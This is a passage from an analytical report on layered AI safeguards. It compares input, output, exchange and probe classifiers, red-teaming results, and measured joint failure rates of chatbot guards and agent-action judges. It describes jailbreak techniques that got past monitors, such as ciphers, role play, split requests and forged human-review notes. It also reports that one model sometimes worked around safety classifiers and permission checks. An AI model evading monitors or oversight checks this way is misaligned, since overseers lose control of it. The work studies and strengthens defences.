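Developers also use language models to write the examples that teach a classifier what to block, as Anthropic does for its input and output classifiers. If the classifier, the model that writes its examples and the policy model all come from one family, the classifier may inherit the policy model's blind spots. This is an inference, because the subliminal learning experiments measured the traits and skills of student models and did not test which harmful requests a classifier misses.

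The closest test, in *Preference Leakage* (2025), concerns AI judges. Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each write answers to 30,000 prompts and trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set. Both large models then judged the two students. A student's related judge is the model that wrote its training answers. The score measures how far the student's win rate under that judge exceeds its average under both judges, as a percentage of that average. A student that wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other scores 20%.

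The bias shrank as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The score was 23.6% when the judge had written the data itself, and 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts, when the data came from a model trained on the judge's output. It was 8.9% when the judge was a closely related model from the writer's family and 2.8% when it was an older relative. The bias did not appear in every case, as pairing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 gave scores near zero.

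Much of this bias came from the style of the answers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges did little better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

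A safety classifier can also inherit weaknesses in more ordinary ways than subliminal learning. If the model that writes its training examples doesn't generate a certain kind of attack, the classifier will have no examples of it to learn from. The classifier may also learn to associate harm with the way its own model family phrases harmful requests, and so miss one in an unfamiliar style. A hidden trait, such as leniency towards a particular subject, would add to these weaknesses. But an output classifier judges the policy model's replies, so training it on examples from the same family may make it more accurate.

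Cleaning the examples may not be enough. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the prompts and the model used to generate training data affected which traits a student acquired. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students still acquired traits from paraphrased data in many cases. Liminal training, the change to the training procedure that it proposes, suppressed the traits better while keeping more of the intended learning.

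A developer could test the inference with four classifiers, two built on the policy model's base model and two on a different one. In each pair, one classifier would be trained on examples written by the policy model's family and the other on examples written by an unrelated model, with the same subjects and labels. The developer would then run the policy model and the classifiers on the same harmful requests, written by people or by a third family of models, and count the requests each classifier missed that the policy model also missed. If this joint miss rate fell mainly when the examples changed, the developer could keep the base model and buy or commission different data, but new examples would not solve the problem if the rate fell only with a different base model.

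## Anthropic's input and output classifiers

Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, trains them on text that Claude models wrote, and uses them to guard Claude. The classifiers therefore have most of the features that might make layers fail together. Anthropic has also published a good deal about how well they work.

The classifiers mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work on nearly every question in a field. A person with no expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to build such a weapon, and a universal jailbreak would supply them.

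### From written rules to training examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a constitution, which here means a plain-English list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. (Anthropic also uses the word for a separate document about the values it wants Claude to have.) For example, the list for chemical weapons forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry.

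A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes requests that fit the items on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. To add variety, the developers translate and rephrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless material from contractors.

Training the classifiers on examples generated from the allowed items improved their robustness by over 40% at a fixed limit on false alarms. A classifier that has learned what harmless chemistry looks like gives it lower scores, so the developer can set a stricter threshold without blocking more harmless requests.

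Anthropic can cover a new danger by adding a line to the list and generating new training examples. But a gap in the list affects every classifier trained from it.

### How the classifiers score a request and a reply

The input classifier is a language model that receives the request inside a fixed set of instructions. The instructions explain what counts as harmful and end with an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. The score is the probability the model gives to "harmful" as the continuation of that sentence.

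The input classifier also learns to block any attempt to teach the policy model a code, whatever the coded text is about. This covers a known weakness of the output classifier, which can't recognise a harmful answer written in a code it can't decode.

The output classifier reads only the reply. The score that can halt it is an estimate, updated after each token, of whether the complete reply will be harmful. During training, the estimate after token t is

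p_t = (1−ω)·σ(z_t) + ω·max(σ(z₁), …, σ(z_t))

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score after token t, and σ converts it to a probability. The setting ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the classifier learns from its estimate at every token, which keeps training stable. Later only the highest estimate so far counts. This matches actual use, where a decision to stop is final.

When the output classifier stops a reply midway, the user can still read the part already shown. In a test of 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the user would have seen harmful content before the output classifier stopped the reply.

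For this version, Sharma and colleagues started both classifiers from a Claude 3.5 Haiku model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Starting from a Haiku model that had already learned to refuse gave worse results, probably because that model had learned a different standard of harm. For instance, it might treat all talk of explosives as forbidden when the list covers only chemical weapons. Starting from the earlier model may also make the layers less alike, since the classifiers lack the quirks of refusal training that some jailbreaks exploit.

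### What the first tests found

An earlier prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

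None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. One had seemed to, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply. Many of the best attempts exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was almost harmless or by getting very long answers that earned points for their length. But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

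The version built from Haiku was much closer to a usable product. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. False alarms were more common in chemistry, where the classifiers blocked 26% of a set of very hard questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

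Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most effective methods included ciphers, role play and substituting harmless words for dangerous ones. The 4.4% figure was an average over a fixed set of prompts, whereas participants in the demonstration could see which attempts failed and adjust.

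The automated grader was also a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of the submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic calculated that correcting for these refusals would have changed only 0.26% of the results, but they are an example of a safeguard's test sharing a trait with the safeguard.

### How much each layer added

Sharma and colleagues also tested the model with different layers in place, using a random sample of the prompts that attackers had sent to the prototype.

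| Layers in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate is low even with no safeguards, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers. Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier stopped about six-sevenths of the remaining attacks, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of those that got past it.

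The 0.5% is the joint miss rate for the whole stack on these prompts. Calculating φ for the two classifiers also requires the attack success rate with the output classifier but without the input classifier, which the comparison leaves out. If that rate were 3.5%, φ would be 0, because the output classifier would miss a quarter of the attacks that get past the policy model, the same share it misses among those that also get past the input classifier. If the rate were 1%, φ would be about 0.28. Both rates are consistent with the published figures.

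Failures can also be correlated across requests. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of the classifiers with an attacker who needs help with all 50 steps of a scientific process. They assume the attacker gets a detailed answer on 60% of the steps and a partial one on the others, and that each step is independent. The attacker is then about 100,000 times less likely to finish than with an unguarded model. But a jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the next. If the attacker instead had a 60% chance of finding a jailbreak that gave detailed answers on every step, the chance of finishing would be about 60% of what it is without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative, and their testers found no such jailbreak, but the 100,000-fold reduction depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

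### Why one classifier replaced two

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that still worked. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others got the policy model to answer in terms that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. An attacker could combine the two methods to get past both classifiers.

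These attacks often made the policy model less useful. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. The difference between those two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

Even if the input and output classifiers had nothing in common, both could miss a case because neither had enough evidence to recognise it. Giving AI overseers different information is one proposed defence against collusion, but it can also leave each overseer with only part of the evidence it needs.

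Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then, as the policy model generates its reply, checks the reply together with the request. The first exchange classifier was an ordinary input classifier used this way without special training. Later versions added screening that takes less compute. Red teamers, people paid to attack the system, tried to break all four designs in the table below. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

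| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

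The exchange classifier's rate of high-risk jailbreaks was less than half that of the older, separate classifiers, but there were so few jailbreaks that chance could explain the difference. If the two designs were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read the replies, which may account for some of the gain. The better argument for the change is that some attacks can be recognised only when request and reply are read together.

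The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from the original paper's 0.38% to the final system's 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third.

Reading more can also expose a classifier to more manipulation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers got past early classifiers with notes falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material. Anthropic fixed this weakness, but an exchange classifier still reads whatever the attacker writes, while an output classifier sees such a note only if the attacker gets the policy model to repeat it.

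### Reading the policy model's activations

The final design adds an activation probe, a very small classifier that, like some of OpenAI's, reads the policy model's internal activations. After each token it calculates

p_t = σ(w·a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers (the successive stages of its network), and w and b are the weights and constant learned in training. The policy model has already computed the activations, so the probe only has to compute a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

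Training a probe is harder than using one because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. A probe that learned equally from every token would rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens to get a score z_t, and weighted each token during training in proportion to exp(z_t). A token with a score of 3 then counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2. This weighting lets the probe treat the opening as harmless and heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which would stop the whole reply.

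On about 7,000 conversations from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two separate classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, as measured by rank correlation.

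The probe and the separate classifiers were trained on the same examples. In these experiments, the probe was even trained on scores from another classifier, which Anthropic had built from the same Claude Sonnet 4 whose activations the probe read. The lower correlation therefore probably comes from reading activations instead of text. It is a reason to expect a lower φ, but it doesn't measure φ, which depends only on the attacks that both layers miss at their chosen thresholds.

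A probe can use information that no outside classifier has, but it depends on the policy model's own representation of the text. One attack may therefore defeat both the model and the probe, a drawback Alotaibi and Ahmed noted for filters that rely on the policy model's own signals. A separate classifier processes the text independently and may still detect the attack.

Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. That may be true, but the 7,000 conversations came from people attacking other defences. In earlier work on probes in 2025, Anthropic researchers cautioned that such results need confirmation from attackers who can adapt to the new defence. The later red-teaming allowed adaptation, but it tested the whole system, so it can't show how well the probe would resist attacks on its own.

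### The second classifier is not a backup

In the final design the probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to an exchange classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

A trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. This keeps the cost to roughly 1% of that of running Claude Opus 4.

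It also lets a harmful request through if either the probe fails to pass it on or the combined score is too low, whereas in the stacks considered so far, every layer had to miss it. If the probe fails to pass on 10 of 1,000 harmful exchanges, even a perfect exchange classifier would leave those 10 unblocked, because it never reads them. The arrangement reduces false alarms, since a suspicious score from the probe is not enough to block a harmless exchange. But to avoid extra misses, the developer has to set the probe's threshold low and accept that most of what it passes on will be harmless.

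The exchange classifier has no veto, even over the cases it reads. Suppose the system blocks at a combined score of 0, and a case reaches the second stage with a probe score of −1. If the exchange classifier scores it +1, the combined score is −0.1 and the reply continues. Madison's branches could each block an action alone, whereas these two layers work more like committee members with differently weighted votes. The policy model can still refuse by itself.

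Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Such results depend on who is attacking. Participants in the bounty for the previous design also found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all the questions, but expert testers outside the bounty used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for it.

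### What the layers have in common

| | Policy model's refusals | Exchange classifier | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Anthropic's general document on Claude's values | List of allowed and forbidden content | The same list |
| Training examples | General assistant training | Model-written requests and replies | The same kind of examples |
| Network | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A weighted sum of Sonnet 4.5's activations |
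| Training objective | Answer helpfully and refuse what is harmful | Predict whether an exchange is harmful | The same |
| Power to block | Can refuse alone | Only in combination with the probe | Passes cases on, then shares the decision |

Anthropic builds all three and can change any of them. The exchange classifier and the probe appear to have the most in common, because a gap in the list or in the model-written examples would affect both, and so might any trait passed on by subliminal learning. The policy model and the exchange classifier have different jobs and training, but both are Claude models. Neither paper tests a classifier built on another company's model, so the published results don't show how much protection Anthropic loses by using a single model family.

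### The classifiers in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes one model sold in two forms with identical weights. Fable, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones for vetted users. Preventing such work in Fable therefore depends heavily on the classifiers, because the underlying model can do it.

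Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers because the model is more capable, and accepts that they will block some harmless work. The classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. The card's executive summary doesn't report how often harmful requests get past both the model's refusals and the classifiers.

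It does report that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during use inside Anthropic. These and a few related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task. The classifier papers tested safeguards against people trying to get past them, so their results provide little evidence about a policy model that tries to get past them itself.

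A classifier also has to be running to work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered these contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic needed a separate check that the classifiers were on wherever people used the models, since better training data or a different base model would not have helped.

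## Two safeguard stacks whose joint failures were measured

Anthropic's papers don't establish how much its layers' failures overlap, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that in general "nobody says what a layer is worth". Two other studies from 2026 measured such overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a chatbot. Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) compared fixed rules with AI judges on actions an agent might take on a computer.

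### Three questions about seven safeguards

The policy model in the main experiment was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and it had seven safeguards. The strongest was a guard classifier that checked both requests and answers. Two probes read Vicuna's activations at different depths, and two filters checked for unusual text. Another safeguard added instructions that encourage refusal. The last sent several slightly altered copies of each prompt and followed the majority of the responses.

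Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack three times against each safeguard. The attack took 100 harmful requests and searched for wordings that would get a harmful answer. It had information about which safeguard was in place. An attack succeeded if a harmful answer came out, so the result depended on Vicuna as well as on the safeguard.

They separated three questions that are easy to confuse.

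- Are the same harmful requests reachable past each safeguard? Here the attack finds a new wording for each safeguard, and the comparison is between the requests on which it succeeds.
- Do two safeguards miss the same prompt? Here both receive identical wording, as the formula for the joint miss rate requires.
- What gets past the assembled stack? Here the attack faces all the safeguards at once.

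The answers can differ because an attacker might need one wording to get a request past a text filter and another to get it past the guard classifier. Each safeguard can then fail on that request, although neither wording would get past both.

### Repeated attacks agree even with no safeguard

On the question of reachable requests, the 15 pairs that exclude the guard classifier had error correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard. Those runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564 (0.620 on average), so the high correlations between safeguards may not mean that the safeguards share weaknesses.

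Some requests are easier to get Vicuna to answer, so two attacks tend to succeed on the same ones even without a safeguard. Safeguards can't be responsible for that correlation, so the baseline for comparing a pair of them is 0.620, not 0.

Five pairs exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026. That is much less than the spread of 0.094 among the three baseline estimates, and the 95% interval for a typical pair was 0.343 wide. The two probes, which shared training data and read the same network, had the highest value, 0.646, but even they did not clearly exceed the baseline. One author also relabelled several hundred answers by hand, and with those labels no pair exceeded the baseline.

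This experiment can't show that the safeguards themselves caused their shared failures, but it doesn't show that they are independent either. An earlier version of the study, based on a single run of the attack, found correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 and presented them as evidence that layers fail together. The layers do fail together, but much of the overlap probably existed before anyone added them.

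Pairs that included the guard classifier had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110. But φ can't be high when one layer rarely fails and the other usually does, so a low value doesn't mean the layers back each other up well. The attack succeeded on 3% of requests against the guard classifier and on 72% against one of the text filters. With those rates, φ can't exceed about 0.11, and it reaches that value when the filter fails on everything that gets past the guard. The measured correlation for this pair was 0.110, which suggests that the filter would have caught almost nothing the guard missed.

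### Safeguards that do nothing fail together perfectly

To answer the question about identical prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard, as well as unprotected Vicuna, the same 800 prompts, which the attack had produced in its various searches.

One text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked a single prompt. In both cases the user got Vicuna's own answer, just as with no safeguard, so the correlation is not evidence that the two work in the same way. The other filter blocked seven prompts and the other probe blocked 30. Four of the seven safeguards therefore had almost no effect at the thresholds Alotaibi and Ahmed had chosen to block 1% of ordinary instructions.

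A high count of blocked prompts can mislead as well. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses more readily, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. The results with the probe still had a correlation of 0.965 with those without it, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A developer who reported that the probe stops 64% of attacks would be crediting it with prompts that Llama would have refused on its own. Testing the policy model alone on the same prompts reveals both mistakes and takes little effort.

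### What gets past the assembled stack

A tester can predict how a stack will perform by testing each safeguard separately and counting the requests on which all of them failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of direct attacks on the assembled stack.

| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
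| Six, without the guard classifier | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |

The full stack of seven safeguards was statistically indistinguishable from the guard classifier alone. Without the guard classifier, the other six together outperformed the best of them by 7.4 percentage points instead of the predicted 17.4. Four pairs of safeguards were also attacked, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

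Multiplying the six individual rates would have given a far worse prediction, about 14%. Each rate already includes the requests that Vicuna refuses by itself, so multiplying them counts those refusals six times. With this method, even six safeguards that did nothing would seem to reduce attack success from 74% to 16%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% to interactions among the safeguards. Chance variation in whether an attack succeeds probably accounts for some of it. If two attacks on unprotected Vicuna each succeeded on 74% of requests, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67% of requests. Counting the requests on which separate attacks all succeed therefore makes a stack look stronger than it is, even if its safeguards have no effect.

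The prediction can also be too high. In the earlier version of the study, which set the thresholds differently, separate tests predicted that 19% of attacks would get past six safeguards, but none did.

False refusals were harder to predict than attack success. On 100 harmless requests designed to resemble the harmful ones, Vicuna alone refused 8%. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

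If their refusals had been unrelated, the safeguards would together have refused 81% of the harmless requests. The actual share was lower, so they tended to refuse the same requests. Combining them into one stack cancelled the benefit of this overlap. Because some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions, the stack refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. On another set of 400 harmless requests, it refused 398, too many for anyone to sell such a chatbot, however few attacks succeeded.

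### A guard that held against only one attack

The guard classifier reduced the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different automated attack, which succeeded against the guard 19% of the time. It used a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the main attack, so its higher success rate didn't come from trying more prompts.

The new attack tried so few prompts that it succeeded on only 22% of requests against unprotected Vicuna, compared with 19% when the guard was in place. The guard thus seems to have made little difference, although the two figures come from separate searches that didn't use identical prompts. The two attacks also mostly succeeded on different requests. Of the 64 requests where at least one attack got past the guard, the new attack alone succeeded on 55, the main attack alone on six, and both on three.

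A developer who had tested only the main attack would have kept the guard classifier and dropped nearly everything else. That may still be the right choice, but the 3% depends as much on the particular attacker as on the guard. The finding about pairs held up better under the new attack, where the baseline correlation was 0.296 and no pair exceeded it by more than 0.030.

The policy models are old and small, at about seven billion parameters each, and Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna partly because it is weak. Error correlation is undefined when a layer never fails and imprecise when failures are rare, so the method is least informative about the safeguards that work best. On Llama-2-7b-chat, where the attack succeeded only 15% of the time, the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely to judge any pair against them. The study also covered only single prompts, not long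 conversations or agents, and its figures shouldn't be applied to the stacks around Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

### Fixed rules and model judges on agent actions

Yang tested layers that approve or block an agent's actions, such as a command that deletes data or sends a password to another computer. Of the 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed, and 180 deserve only a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of the error counts.

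One layer was 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The other four layers were language models acting as judges, three Claude models and one from OpenAI. Every layer judged the same actions, so the results answer the question about identical inputs.

| Pair | Missed by each, out of 560 | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 75 (13.4%) and 59 (10.5%) | 7 (1.3%) | 7.9 (1.4%) |
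| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 59 (10.5%) and 59 (10.5%) | 29 (5.2%) | 6.2 (1.1%) |

Haiku is more accurate than the rules, but the rules are the better backup for Opus. Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, the rules stopped 52 and Haiku stopped 30.

To express this as one number, Yang defines the multiplication-equivalent layers of a stack as

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

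The geometric mean of two layers' miss rates is the square root of their product. If k independent layers each have a miss rate of m, their joint miss rate is mᵏ and n equals k. If the layers instead all miss the same cases, their joint miss rate is m and n equals 1.

For the rules and Opus,

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(√(0.134 × 0.105)) = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06

For Haiku and Opus,

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32

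The rules and Opus together perform about as well as two independent layers would, with a 95% interval from 1.72 to 2.48 layers. Haiku and Opus together are equivalent to about one and a third independent layers, with an interval from 1.16 to 1.49. The estimate for the rules and Opus is much less precise because it is based on only seven joint misses.

The measure can mislead when miss rates are unequal, because its lowest possible value is then above 1. Yang also tried another rule engine, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Pairing it with Opus would give a score of about 1.87 even if it caught nothing that Opus missed. Its actual scores with the judges, between 1.91 and 1.97, therefore provide almost no evidence about independence. For the two pairs in the table, the lowest possible values are 1.06 and 1.00, so the contrast between them is real.

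All four judges together were worth only 1.79 layers, though this estimate rests on just five joint misses. Adding a judge from another company did not help much either. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on part of the data, and its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, about the same as pairs of Claude models. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found on leaderboard questions.

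### A more accurate layer that added nothing

Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services to the rule layer. This reduced the rules' own miss rate by 20%, but the rules and judges together caught no more dangerous actions than before.

This could happen with the rules and Opus. Opus caught 68 of the 75 actions that the rules missed. If new rules caught 15 of those 68, the rule layer's misses would fall from 75 to 60, but both layers would still miss the same seven actions. n would drop from 2.06 to about 1.95, because the rule layer's own miss rate would improve while the joint miss rate stayed unchanged.

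A team responsible for the rules would see their miss rate fall by a fifth and report progress. The improvement might help if the judges were ever offline, but it doesn't make the stack safer in normal operation. To improve the stack, the team would have to write rules for the seven actions that Opus also misses.

The result shows that a layer's own accuracy isn't enough to decide which layer to improve. The very inaccurate rule engine caught some actions that three judges had all missed, while the new pack caught none. This evidence comes from one rule pack and mostly from one collection of actions, so it doesn't mean that better rules are generally useless.

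### When sending a case to a person counts as a catch

Each layer could also return a verdict of "review", which sends the action to a person, but Yang's stack had no person in it. The figures so far count these verdicts as catches. Yang also calculated every result with them counted as misses.

The choice mattered because the judges referred actions for review at very different rates. OpenAI's judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other three referred 2, 12 and 17. Yang reports that the scoring rule reversed five conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that referred the most actions.

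| Finding about OpenAI's judge or the stacks that include it | Review counted as a catch | Review counted as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the four | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
| Its correlations with the other judges | 0.146 to 0.253 | At least 0.328 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dangerous actions it catches that three Claude judges all miss | 21 | 13 |
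| Multiplication-equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Some of these changes are closer to large reductions than reversals. OpenAI's judge, for instance, still adds 13 catches under the stricter rule. But the choice of rule seriously affects how accurate the judge appears. A judge that sent every action to a person would have a miss rate of zero under the generous rule, even though it would stop nothing in a system with no reviewer.

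The true miss rate lies between 1.4% and 9.8%, depending on how often people catch what a judge sends them for review. The contrast between the two main pairs holds under either scoring. When "review" counts as a miss, the rules and Opus are equivalent to 2.09 layers, and the two Claude judges are still equivalent to 1.32.

### Shared mechanism or shared difficulty

Two judges might miss the same action because they work in the same way, or because the action would be hard for any layer to recognise. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that difficulty alone can produce joint failures. If the judges work in the same way, the developer should replace one with a different kind of layer. But if the action is hard to recognise from its text, a different kind of layer that reads the same text may fail too, and the developer would do better to give the layers more evidence.

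A researcher can separate the explanations by comparing cases of equal difficulty and seeing how much correlation remains. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded against unprotected Vicuna. After they adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among pairs that excluded the guard classifier fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Difficulty accounted for 83% under another statistical method. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the drop was only 34%.

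Yang had no unprotected model for comparison, so he scored an action as difficult if layers outside the pair also missed it. Difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the excess joint misses when he measured it using only the other two judges, and 31.8% when he added the rules. When he also counted "review" as a miss, the shares were 61.8% and 48.1%.

The method can't distinguish difficulty from a blind spot that all the judges share. If every language model misses a certain kind of command, the judges outside the pair miss it too, and the method counts the command as hard. The rules may easily catch the same command, so including them makes difficulty seem less important. The chatbot study has a similar problem because it measured difficulty with the model that the safeguards surround. Neither study has a measure of difficulty that is independent of the mechanisms the measure is supposed to rule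 out.

Yang also tested whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, are a shared weakness of the judges. Disguised commands fooled two judges at once less often than ordinary commands did. But no pair of judges had more than three joint misses on encoded or indirect commands, so the test could have failed to detect a modest effect.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the common policy model to explain why safeguards fail together. They say that testing this would require changing the policy model while keeping the safeguards fixed, and their experiment didn't isolate that change.

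### Unfamiliar actions and absent attackers

The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of two of Yang's three collections. In the third, which covers cloud services, user permissions and automated software builds, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. The default rules weren't written for those subjects. Whatever its correlation with the judges, a layer like that lets through about half of what the judges miss.

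This uneven performance also affects how independent the rules and judges appear. On the unfamiliar collection, Opus missed only one action, and the rules missed it too. In the pooled data, the odds that the rules miss an action are 0.86 times as high when Opus misses it as when Opus catches it. This makes the layers look complementary, partly because the rules failed mostly on subjects where the judges were strong. After adjusting for differences between the collections, the odds are 2.18 times as high. That figure is too uncertain to establish a real association, but it doesn't support a claim of independence.

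Yang reports that he detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but he doesn't claim that they are independent. He planned tests that could have shown them to be nearly independent, and the results didn't meet the standard he had set. The rules did pass one test with a looser limit, but he discarded it because a pair of plainly correlated judges also passed.

The contrast between rules and judges was weaker when Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky scripts from RedCode-Exec, a public test set from another team. Every layer missed most of the scripts when "review" counted as a miss, and the rules missed 431. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. A judge was still better paired with the rules than with another judge, but those pairs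 were only about halfway to independence.

The judges' miss rates were also unstable. For 50 of 112 batches, the system answered with Claude Opus 4.8 although Yang had requested Opus 5, which he discovered only because he had logged the model's name on every call. In another collection run, an older version of Claude Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions, while the newer one had missed 95. The values of n for the pairs barely changed despite these differences, so the contrast between rules and judges is more credible than any single miss rate.

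The most important limit of Yang's experiment is that it had no adaptive attacker. The joint miss rate of 1.3% is an average over the three main collections, but an attacker could choose to submit only actions like the seven that both layers missed. The guard classifier's miss rate rose from 3% to 19% when the attacker changed. Yang also built the rule layer himself, and the three collections came from the same project.

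## Payment monitors that read different evidence

Yang's rules and judges all read the same text. If an attacker had forged that text, none of them would have had other evidence to check it against. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studies what happens when monitors read different evidence.

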